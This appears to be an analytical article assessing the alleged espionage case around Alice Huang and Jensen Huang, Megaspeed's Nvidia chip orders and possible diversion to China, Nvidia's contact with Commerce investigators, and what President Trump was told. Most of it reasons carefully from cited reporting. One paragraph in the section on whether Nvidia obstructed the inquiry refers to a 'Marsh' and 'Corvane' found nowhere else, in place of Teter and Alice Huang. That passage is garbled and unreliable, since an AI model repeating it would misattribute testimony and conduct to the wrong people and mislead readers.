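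People who are sceptical about the case against Alice Huang can fairly compare it to that of Wen Ho Lee, whom unnamed officials also accused of spying for China. In March 1999 the New York Times, citing government sources, reported that China had stolen American nuclear weapons secrets and that a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory was the suspect. The laboratory fired Lee within days. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him, and the newspaper published a long note on the shortcomings of its coverage.

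Leakers also choose what to leak. An official who thinks Nvidia has too much influence in Washington, or who wants tighter controls on chips, has an obvious reason to pass on the most alarming reading of the file. No public evidence shows that this was the motive here, but readers cannot check because the sources are unnamed.

On the other hand, these leaks have been fairly reliable so far. The sources correctly said that the two Huangs had a close relationship, although Nvidia described their dealings as "not unusual". The Financial Times called the relationship romantic two days before Jensen Huang admitted having been unfaithful. This suggests that the sources had seen real intelligence about the couple, or had heard about it from someone who had.

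That should make one somewhat more inclined to believe the rest. Surveillance is well suited to detecting an affair, because lovers call each other and what they say usually needs little interpretation. Recruitment is harder to detect, because a competent officer would do it in person and avoid the word "recruit", so analysts would have to infer it from incomplete evidence. The leaks could be reliable about the affair and still overstate the ministry's role.

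### The denials

China's foreign ministry rejected the allegation the day after it appeared. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying the first New York Times report was "based on groundless speculation" and "nothing more than an attempt to smear China". The denial is very weak evidence either way, because Beijing would say the same whether or not the allegation was true. Guo also spoke before any newspaper had reported that Alice Huang was recruited or when her contacts took place.

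Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that during their dealings he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy. He may well be telling the truth, but his belief is little evidence of whether the agencies are right, because a spy would try to keep her target from suspecting her. It matters more to whether he was reckless or disloyal.

Alice Huang has not replied to the allegation. Tatlow writes that Newsweek tried to reach her through the Chinese messaging service WeChat and through Megaspeed, without success. Neither she nor Kang answered the New York Times's request for comment on 22 November, and the Chinese embassy did not respond either. She would have good reasons to keep quiet even if she were innocent. US prosecutors are interested in her, and if she is in China, she may not be free to discuss the Ministry of State Security with an American newspaper.

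The Straits Times reports that President Trump and other allies of Jensen Huang have also questioned whether Alice Huang was a spy, although US officials say Trump's advisers had told him of her links to the ministry. Trump has access to the intelligence, so his doubts might carry a lot of weight if he had explained them, but he has not. He has praised Jensen Huang in public and, according to the same officials, regards him as a valuable ally.

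### Which explanation fits the evidence

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now runs the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, told Tatlow that "the most unlikely" possibility was that Alice Huang was an officer of the ministry. If she was, he thought, the ministry was probably already using Megaspeed for its operations when it placed her there, and later saw an opportunity in Jensen Huang. Her earlier years in television and finance give little support to the idea, since they could be an officer's cover but also fit an ordinary career.

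Mattis's second possibility is that she was a willing recruit who took direction. Even then, he said, the ministry might have told her to pursue Jensen Huang, or she might have seen his value to it herself. Only the first scenario matches the honeypot described in headlines. Tatlow's remaining possibility is that the ministry drew her in after the relationship had begun.

The dates favour this last explanation, though not decisively. The two Huangs met in 2023, and by Jensen Huang's account the affair began in the second half of 2024. Alice Huang's first reported contact with the ministry came in the spring of 2025. CBS News reported that the ministry's requests for information also came after the affair began. If the ministry had sent her to seduce him, it would have had to be in touch with her by 2024 at the latest, and no public report says that it was.

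However, the agencies may only have begun listening in 2025, in which case their record would start then, whatever she had been doing before. "At least a year" of surveillance, counted back from October 2026, is consistent with a start in spring 2025. The lack of evidence from 2023 and 2024 therefore counts against a honeypot only to the extent that the agencies could have found such evidence, for instance in old messages or from a human source. Outsiders do not know what the agencies had.

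Contact with the ministry from 2025 onwards also does little to show whether the affair began as a plot, because it is about what one would expect either way. The ministry certainly wanted what Jensen Huang had. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) carries a report that the ministry had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to collect intelligence on the chip industry and help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. A service with that mission would take an interest in any Chinese citizen who was sleeping with Nvidia's chief executive, however the affair had started. If it was watching her, as US officials told Congress it may have been, it could have found out about the affair without her help.

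The same goes for the claim that the ministry recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. Intelligence services usually recruit people for the access they already have, so the claim need not mean she was a honeypot. By 2024 Alice Huang was attending industry conferences and private executive dinners, and according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, she also knew the leaders of Gigabyte, a major assembler of Nvidia supercomputers. She also had a commercial motive for making these contacts, since Megaspeed was starting to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

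The public evidence supports the three judgements to very different degrees. The claim that she had repeated contact with a ministry officer is probably true, since it is specific and nobody has rebutted it in detail. It is plausible that she knowingly worked for the ministry, and the agencies may well believe it, but this claim rests on the word of people who have shown the public no evidence. The claim that the ministry sent her to seduce Jensen Huang is possible but has the least support, even though it is the version in most of the headlines.

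The reports do not say when Kang Wei began working for the ministry. Jensen Huang met him through the video game industry before meeting Alice Huang, according to reporting by The Information that Tatlow cites. If Kang was already working with the ministry by then, it had a route to Nvidia's chief executive before the affair, and the late date of her first reported contact would matter much less. If he started later, he may just have been the person through whom the ministry reached her. The Justice Department may find out when his work began, since it is looking into possible foreign-agent offences by Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say*. The main US law on unregistered foreign agents covers people who agree to act under a foreign government's direction or control, so prosecutors who used it would have to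 prove that she took instructions, and contact alone would not be enough.

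## Megaspeed and whether its chips reached China

The espionage allegation relies on classified surveillance, but much of the evidence about Megaspeed's chips comes from contracts, company filings and loan documents that reporters have read. Restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres in China with ties to Alice Huang, and Megaspeed ordered tens of thousands of such chips, but it is much less clear that the chips in China came from Megaspeed. The company's records suggest that its main business was renting computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, from data centres elsewhere in Asia.

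### From online games to AI chips

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese online game developer. The rule that put Megaspeed on the Entity List still gives "7Road International" as an alias of its Singapore and Thai arms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alice Huang acquired a controlling stake in March 2023. She was chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025, according to the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. The company says she left two months later.

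The change of owner became important in October 2023, when Washington extended the controls to buyers with a Chinese parent. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for Nvidia's best chips if 7Road had still owned it, but under Alice Huang it could present itself as a Singapore company with no Chinese parent. Her purchase had the effect of getting round the new rule, though she can hardly have intended this, since the rule did not exist when she bought the stake.

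Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets by the end of 2024, according to financial statements cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed some of the largest hardware orders. Most of the data centre space was also in Malaysia. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years, and it had smaller leases with three other operators. It also had projects in Thailand and Indonesia.

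The customer that appears most often in its records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

### What the $2 billion and the $13.3 billion count

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. In December 2026 Reuters reported a figure of $13.3 billion, based on internal documents. AsiaOne carried the Reuters article as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the amount in Singapore dollars. The $2 billion and $13.3 billion figures measure different things, and Megaspeed did not buy another $11 billion of chips between the two reports.

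The $2 billion is an estimate of purchases. The $13.3 billion is the total of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which cover Megaspeed's purchase agreements, customer contracts, borrowing and leases. That total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

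Reuters also published a list of the largest entries, carried as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Added up by type, they come to about $10 billion:

| Type of entry | Sum of the largest listed entries |
|---|---|
| Computing services and deposits, Apex | $5.6 billion |
| Hardware ordered from one supplier, Aivres | $2.5 billion |
| Data centre space in Malaysia | $1.9 billion |
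| Deals between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries | $0.3 billion |

The $13.3 billion total seems to include at least one set of machines twice. In July 2025 Megaspeed recorded an $804 million order for 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Under a separate $1.1 billion agreement, Megaspeed promised Alibaba's subsidiary Apex 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) Nvidia rates a full GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, and 249 × 180 is exactly 44,820, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Megaspeed was apparently buying 249 racks and renting all of them to Apex, and the total includes both the purchase and the rental.

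The same thing may have happened with an older model, the H200. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers the same number of computing modules.

Hardware orders of about $2.5 billion are fairly close to the $2 billion reported in 2025, especially since the GB300 racks and their components, worth $940 million, were ordered late and may never have arrived. Neither figure shows how much of the hardware, if any, Megaspeed diverted.

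### How many chips that is

In the order list, Megaspeed recorded 2,362 servers with H100 chips at $578 million, or about $245,000 each. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, so each chip cost roughly $31,000, including its share of the server. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 65,000 chips.

Newer chips cost more, at about $45,000 each for those in a GB300 rack. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 249 racks hold 17,928. If Megaspeed had spent the whole $2 billion on these chips, it would have got about 45,000.

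The listed orders from Aivres come to 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips, plus the 249 racks. If the supplier delivered everything, that is about 70,000 chips.

These machines would draw roughly 100 megawatts, at about 10 kilowatts per server and 140 per rack. That is close to the 96 megawatts in the YTL agreement, before counting the other leases. A company that meant to ship all its chips to China would not need to commit to seven years of data centre space in Malaysia. The leases are therefore moderately good evidence that Megaspeed intended to run most of the hardware there, though they don't prove that the machines stayed.

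### Renting computing power to Alibaba

For most of Megaspeed's existence, it was generally legal to rent Chinese users remote access to restricted chips outside China, unless the provider knew the computing would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on such access through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. AsiaOne reported that the rule requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese firms.

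The evidence that Megaspeed was in this business is strong, because the Apex contracts are for computing power and the customer belongs to Alibaba. But the records do not identify the final users, and Reuters could not tell whether anyone in China logged in.

Deposits from Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary, make the lawful reading harder to accept. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million a machine in each case. Four months later, Megaspeed ordered GB300 racks at $3.2 million each, before extra components. If the machines were comparable, Apex's deposits covered roughly the full purchase price, a large amount for a customer renting them.

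Culper, the investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if people believed this, but corporate records support part of the allegation. Cheong and Liang found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under an agreement dated 18 June 2024. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

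Financing a supplier is legal. But the 2023 rules were also meant to stop others from acquiring restricted chips on a Chinese company's behalf. A prosecutor could argue that Megaspeed did this for Alibaba, since Apex supplied the money, could use the machines and had a claim on equipment if the deal failed. Megaspeed could answer that it owned the hardware, ran the data centres and sold a service, as other cloud companies do. No court has ruled on this question.

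Alibaba calls the blacklisting of Apex "erroneous" and denies that any restricted chips were diverted (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Nothing in the contracts contradicts this denial, because renting chips in Malaysia does not involve moving them.

### Buying through a lawful intermediary

Nvidia's chips usually reach data centres through other companies, which build them into servers and sell the servers. Megaspeed's largest listed purchases came from Aivres Systems, a Californian server manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military.

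Even so, the orders may have been lawful. Until 29 September 2025, the Entity List applied only to the companies it named. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this when it extended the restrictions to firms at least half-owned by a listed company. A server maker with a shareholder on the list could therefore sell to a Malaysian company that had no Chinese parent. Reuters could not determine whether any of the deals needed a licence or whether anyone had obtained one.

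Whether Aivres would have needed a licence to sell the same racks to Apex itself depends on the date. The 2023 rules required one because Apex has a Chinese parent. Around May 2025 the Commerce Department created what NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) calls a "potential loophole" for Chinese companies located outside China, which the department moved to close on 31 May 2026. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought such companies had very likely bought chips at scale, according to investingLive (2026). The Commerce Department did not make data centres switch off chips they had already installed.

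### The servers found in China

Shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout this period, and Washington did not authorise sales of the H100 or the Blackwell chips there. President Trump announced a partial exception for the H200 in December 2025, saying he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. But on 24 February an official in charge of enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). None had been delivered by the end of May.

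The New York Times nevertheless found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province that have ties to Alice Huang and her family. The Straits Times carried the article as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The companies had pledged the servers as collateral for loans, and the lenders had registered the pledges with China's central bank. The filings do not mention Nvidia, but they list serial numbers. The reporters identified the processors by looking up these numbers on the websites of the server makers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

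Most of the servers had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwells. Many of the filings predated Trump's decision on the H200, so it is hard to see how those machines could have arrived legally. The H100 and H200 servers went to two companies. Alice Huang's business partner Kang Wei chaired one of them, Wuhu Century Longteng, until 2024.

Bloomberg used similar filings to find Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). One firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged equipment including a GB300 rack to secure a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with slightly older GB200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shuoyao acknowledged ties to Megaspeed but said they were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation"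 (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026).

This is good evidence that somebody smuggled chips to people around Alice Huang. A borrower could in theory have invented its collateral, but it would have had to find real serial numbers for the right models. The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, because a loan filing shows who has a machine but not who sent it.

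The manufacturers don't match well, either. The servers that the New York Times traced came from Super Micro and Gigabyte, whereas Megaspeed's largest listed orders were with Aivres. Megaspeed may have bought from the other two as well, since Reuters listed only the biggest deals, but the 400 servers probably did not come out of those Aivres orders. The quantities are also far apart. At eight chips each, 400 servers hold about 3,200 chips, less than 5 percent of the 70,000 that Megaspeed ordered from Aivres. (If some of the Blackwell machines were full racks, the number would be higher.)

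Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Both replies are consistent with a chain of middlemen in which the manufacturer never deals with the final owner.

*Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) puts Alice Huang at the centre of that network. She could have played that role without using Megaspeed's own chips, for instance by introducing Chinese buyers to other sellers.

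Megaspeed's own records show that its Singapore company signed a $42 million supplement for 166 units of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to sell in China under the 2022 rules. Washington banned those sales too in October 2023. The entry looks odd because a data centre in Singapore had little reason to prefer a slower chip that, at about $253,000 a unit, was not cheap. Megaspeed may have been dealing in machines that were already in China, which could have been legal, or taking whatever it could get during a shortage.

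### How a chip gets past the seller

Diversion works because each company in the chain sees only its own customer. A smuggler typically starts with a buyer outside China that has an innocent owner and a plausible business and is not on any government list. The buyer orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor, which checks the buyer's name, address and stated purpose and finds nothing wrong. Nvidia may learn the name of the declared final customer, but it has sold its chips to the server maker and has to rely largely on what others report.

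The servers then go to the declared address or a nearby warehouse, and at this point everyone's paperwork is accurate. The violation happens later, when the buyer sells the servers to another company or hands them to a freight forwarder, who relabels the shipment and sends it on, often through another country. By the time the servers are running in China, they may have passed through several companies since leaving the manufacturer, some of which may have closed down.

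The Department of Justice described a simple form of chip smuggling in an indictment of four people in Florida, which covers September 2023 to November 2025. Prosecutors say the group bought Nvidia chips through a Tampa company that called itself a realtor but did no property business, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. A seller who looked up the company would have had reason to be suspicious, because estate agents don't normally need such chips. A cloud company with real data centres, like Megaspeed, has an obvious use for them, and a few hundred missing servers would be hard to notice among thousands.

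### What inspections and location software can detect

The best way to find out whether machines are missing is for an inspector to compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the seller's records. This requires a complete list of purchases and access to every site. Singaporean law enforcement helped with the June 2025 check on Megaspeed, but it has no authority in Malaysia, where Speedmatrix operated. The joint statement does not give the result.

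A buyer can also move the servers a week after an inspection, or prepare for an announced visit by filling the racks with broken machines that carry the right labels. Even an inspector who finds every server in place cannot see who is using them over the network.

Software can do some of this continuously. Huang told the Senate in a written statement that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. On 30 November Nvidia said it would start requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its products are. Huang gave no technical details, but Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was building a location tool, apparently the same one, that measured how long a chip took to respond to Nvidia's servers.

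Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A faster answer therefore proves that the chip is not in Shanghai, provided the chip signs its answer with a secret key so another computer cannot reply for it. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a bad connection in Malaysia can cause the same delay.

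A smuggler could remove the software or keep the machine off the internet. Nvidia would then see that the chip had stopped reporting and could ask the buyer about it, but would not know where the chip was. The tool that Reuters described was also due to work first on Blackwell chips, while most of the servers found in China had older ones. It could not detect remote access either, because a rack that Alibaba rents in Malaysia is where Nvidia expects it to be.

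### What Nvidia knew and did about Megaspeed

Nvidia checked Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer in 2023. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the joint statement, or in October, according to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel.

The difference matters because Megaspeed recorded its order for the 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, between the two dates. If the government is right, Megaspeed ordered Nvidia's newest product through Aivres a month after Nvidia decided not to sell to it, and either Nvidia had not told its partners or Aivres took the order anyway. If Teter is right, Nvidia had not yet cut Megaspeed off. No one has publicly confirmed that the racks arrived.

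In October 2025, Nvidia publicly described Megaspeed more favourably than either version would suggest. It said that it had visited several of the company's sites, had found no reason to believe that products had been diverted, and regarded Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud business. Nvidia may have believed all of this and still stopped selling to Megaspeed as a precaution. But investors and officials who read the statement would not have guessed that Nvidia had blocked this customer or was about to.

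In December 2026 a spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia's policy was to comply with export controls, "strictly following" the government's lists of sanctioned parties and prohibited users. That is a low standard for a company in its position, because Megaspeed was not on any such list until November 2026 and the regulations also require sellers to act on warning signs. According to AsiaOne, the spokesperson added that Nvidia was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it. Inspur had been on the blacklist for more than three years by then.

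### Huang's changed position on smuggling

In May 2025, the month investigators asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the machines were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack, the type Shuoyao pledged to its bank, is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but freight companies move heavier things every day.

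Huang gave up his general claim that there was little or no smuggling in the first week of December 2026. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that after the House interview on 1 December, a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" that view. Two days later Huang told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (Associated Press, 2026) treated this as the main news of the hearing.

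Huang's position on Megaspeed also changed, though less visibly. The statement he prepared for the House said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." His Senate statement said only that at the time he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and it mentioned recent media reports that raised further questions. The New York Times published its findings on the 400 servers between the two appearances, which may be why he changed the wording.

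Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the price Megaspeed paid for its H100 servers, 140,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls that spring. According to the joint statement, the government has charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The roughly 3,200 chips at the companies around Alice Huang would be about 2 percent of the median estimate for 2024.

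## What the US government knew before the story broke

Long before the New York Times wrote about Alice Huang in October 2026, US export investigators wanted to know where Megaspeed's chips were going, and intelligence agencies were following her contacts with Beijing. According to the newspaper's sources, by the end of 2025 the investigators had stopped work and officials had told the president about the relationship. Jensen Huang says that nobody warned him.

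### The Commerce Department's inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. It said in a joint statement with the Department of Justice that "proactive monitoring" for possible chip diversion had turned up suspicious activity. The departments did not describe the activity, but Megaspeed would have stood out in any review of sales records because it was a young company with a new owner and was ordering advanced chips by the thousand.

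The department's investigators can subpoena records and witnesses from American companies, and sellers must keep their export papers for five years. A violation can bring a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful one can bring up to 20 years in prison. The investigators have much less power over foreign buyers. They need the host government's consent to inspect a site, and only about a dozen officers posted abroad do this work worldwide. Their main threat is the Entity List, which can cut off an uncooperative company's access to American goods.

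By June 2025 the investigators had used most of these powers. They had asked Nvidia for its records, inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. They had not yet found out what had happened to the servers that left Singapore.

Singapore's authorities were also investigating, in their case for false declarations. According to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026), they said that servers with advanced AI chips had gone to Malaysia, and that they suspected someone had then delivered them elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The authorities have said that they did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage.

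Nvidia also had trouble checking its hardware in Malaysia after delivery. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House chairmen that the company did not get "the access that we wanted to get", as quoted in Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026). He recalled that a visit to Malaysia led him to say, "Let's block them now." Investigators would have wanted to know about this, since neither American nor Singaporean officers had authority in Malaysia.

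### The detention in Singapore and Nvidia's call

Singapore took Alice Huang's passport in June 2025, the month of the inspection, and kept it until February 2026, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). But Jensen Huang testified that she called him for help when Singapore detained her in the late summer. He may have meant only that she could not leave the country, which had been true since June, or the police may have taken a further step in August that prompted the call.

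Huang discussed the detention with Teter, who then contacted the Commerce Department. Huang testified that Teter telephoned to ask about it, according to The Straits Times. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Teter had also emailed the agents running the Megaspeed case in August 2025, as summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wrote that their boss, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case.

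The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Hours later he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to an unnamed Commerce official cited by Public Trust Tracker. Later in 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, and the case moved to Justice.

### Whether Nvidia obstructed the inquiry

Mowshowitz made the accusation in a heading, "Nvidia Intervened To Halt an Investigation into Megaspeed". The order of events partly supports him. Nvidia's lawyer contacted the agents in August, and they had stopped work by the end of the year. Some officials told the Times that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. A defendant might later argue, for example, that political appointees had interfered.

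The Republican chairmen of the two House committees say that Nvidia engaged with the government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about Singapore's investigation. They asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to do this as a favour to her, and Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). His answer carries some weight because he was under oath and speaking against his employer's interest. But he was guessing at Jensen Huang's reasons, and by then he believed that Huang had withheld information from him.

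Nvidia also had an ordinary reason to ask for a meeting. Singapore was investigating the head of one of Nvidia's large customers, and Commerce had already demanded records of Nvidia's sales to her company. Any general counsel would have wanted to know how much legal trouble the company faced. Lawyers routinely contact investigators. A prosecutor who wanted to charge obstruction would have to show that Nvidia acted corruptly, and an open request for a meeting does not establish that.

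The mention of Kessler is harder to explain away. Nvidia's lawyers did not need an under secretary's permission to write to agents who had sent the company a records request. Perhaps Teter had asked Kessler first, Kessler had only referred him to the people handling the case, and Teter slightly overstated the referral by calling it permission. Or perhaps Teter wanted the agents to know that he had friends among their superiors. Kessler's later reply to the agents does not reveal what he had told Nvidia before the emails, which would help settle the question.

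Marsh could not have known how dangerous his request was. He has testified that he learned of the affair only in November 2026. If the agents had told him what they had on Corvane, he would naturally have reported it to his chief executive, who by his own Senate testimony was then sleeping with the woman they were investigating. By refusing to meet him, the agents probably prevented a serious leak.

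In its defence, the Commerce Department says it was "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acted "strictly by the book". The agents' refusal and Kessler's reported reply both support this. As of early December 2026, the public had only the official's description of the emails. The emails should still be in the department's files, so Congress can check that description against them.

The department's defence also depends on when the Justice Department took over. The two departments' joint statement placed the change after the June 2025 inspection and did not mention Teter's emails. The New York Times placed the pause later in the year, after the emails. Nvidia cannot have caused the move if Justice had decided by July to take the case, but it could have if Justice decided in the autumn. The Times reported only that the pause followed the emails, not that they caused it. A dated letter between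 the departments would probably show when Justice made the decision. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress have begun to look into the matter.

The Justice Department had a reasonable case for asking for a pause. Only its prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and if another department keeps interviewing witnesses under its civil powers, it may alert suspects and produce inconsistent statements that the defence can use. But the Commerce Department has its own criminal investigators, who often work on chip cases alongside prosecutors and would not normally have to stop altogether.

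Some people inside the Commerce Department describe a wider problem. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source says that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has also accused a top Commerce official of helping Nvidia to "evade export controls". If the insiders are right and Megaspeed was one of these cases, the move to Justice may have saved the investigation, and Nvidia's emails may have helped persuade the agents that the move was necessary. That would reflect badly on Commerce's leadership but would clear Nvidia of ending the inquiry.

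### The case at the Justice Department

Singapore's complaint is the best evidence that the case slowed down after it left Commerce. The Singaporean authorities wanted to know about Alice Huang's dealings with Supermicro, an American manufacturer that had supplied Megaspeed with servers containing Nvidia chips, according to China Money Network. They could not compel an American company to answer, and Supermicro gave them limited help, so they turned to the Justice Department and the FBI. China Money Network gives the date as July 2025, while Public Trust Tracker gives it as September. The Singaporean authorities say they asked repeatedly and received "limited information or assistance".

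Prosecutors have reasons to be slow with foreign requests, since formal legal assistance often takes many months and US law restricts what they may share from a grand jury investigation. But Singapore was offering a great deal in return. It held the passport of the central figure in an American criminal inquiry for eight months, according to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026). In February 2026 Singapore let her leave with a stern warning. The Justice Department lost its easiest chance to question her again, and it had announced no charges against her when the story broke eight months later.

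### What Trump was told

Officials briefed President Trump on the relationship in October 2025 and said they presumed Alice Huang to be a spy, according to the New York Times. China Money Network cites a Times report that Taiwan began monitoring her in 2024 after guidance from the US government. This suggests that American agencies may have noticed her before 2025, though the guidance could have been about chips rather than spying.

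Trump was briefed again in May 2026, aboard Air Force One, on his way to a summit in Beijing. He had invited Jensen Huang along. Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, learned during a refuelling stop in Alaska that Huang would be joining them. He then told the president about the intelligence, according to people who spoke to the Times. This was at least the second time in seven months that Trump had been told, according to *Despite Denial, Trump Was Told on Trip to China About Spying* (Haberman, 2026).

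Rubio had also overseen a highly classified memo, sent to senior officials before the trip, warning that Huang "was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy". Jan Goldman, an intelligence scholar who spent decades in US agencies, dates the memo to late March in an article that Factkeepers reprinted as *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026). If he is right, senior officials had the warning for more than a month, and Huang still joined the president's trip to China.

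Trump denies that he knew in May. "No, I didn't hear about it then," he said on 9 November, when he also said that he had learned of the matter "not too long ago". He was less firm about the memo, which he said "could have been mentioned" but "didn't make much of an impact on me". *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) also reports that a reporter asked him the previous evening whether he wished he had acted sooner on the intelligence. He replied "I don't think so" rather than saying he had never received it, which may suggest that he had.

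The briefings probably took place. The Times had several sources for them, CNN had its own source for the May briefing, and Trump acknowledges that someone may have mentioned the subject. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) relays a later Times report that Trump had at least two warnings that Alice Huang was reporting to Chinese intelligence. It is less clear how much the briefers told him and whether they asked him to decide anything.

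The first reports said that Trump chose to do nothing. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* (Shanklin, 2026) reported this on 29 October, and *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* (Esposito, 2026) said the same day that the president had kept the matter from Huang. Trump has never fully explained his reasons. He has called Huang an "honorable guy" and said he believed Huang's assurance that he had no idea the woman was a spy. But Huang gave him that assurance on 9 November 2026, so it cannot explain what Trump did a year earlier. It is also a poor reason for silence, because if Huang did not know the woman was a spy, he needed a warning.

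Officials told the Times that Trump regards Huang as a valuable ally, which is a more plausible motive for his inaction. Others have pointed to Nvidia's $25 million contribution to Trump's White House ballroom, though the reports do not connect the money to his handling of the intelligence. Frank Figliuzzi, a former FBI counterintelligence chief, considers the president's inaction a bigger story than the affair (Figliuzzi, 2026, *The Nvidia Honeypot*).

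Trump has a partial defense. Presidents hear a great deal of intelligence, much of it uncertain, and agencies do not usually need a president's permission to act on a case like this. As late as 12 November 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. If Trump's advisers gave him the finding without a recommendation, they share the blame for what followed.

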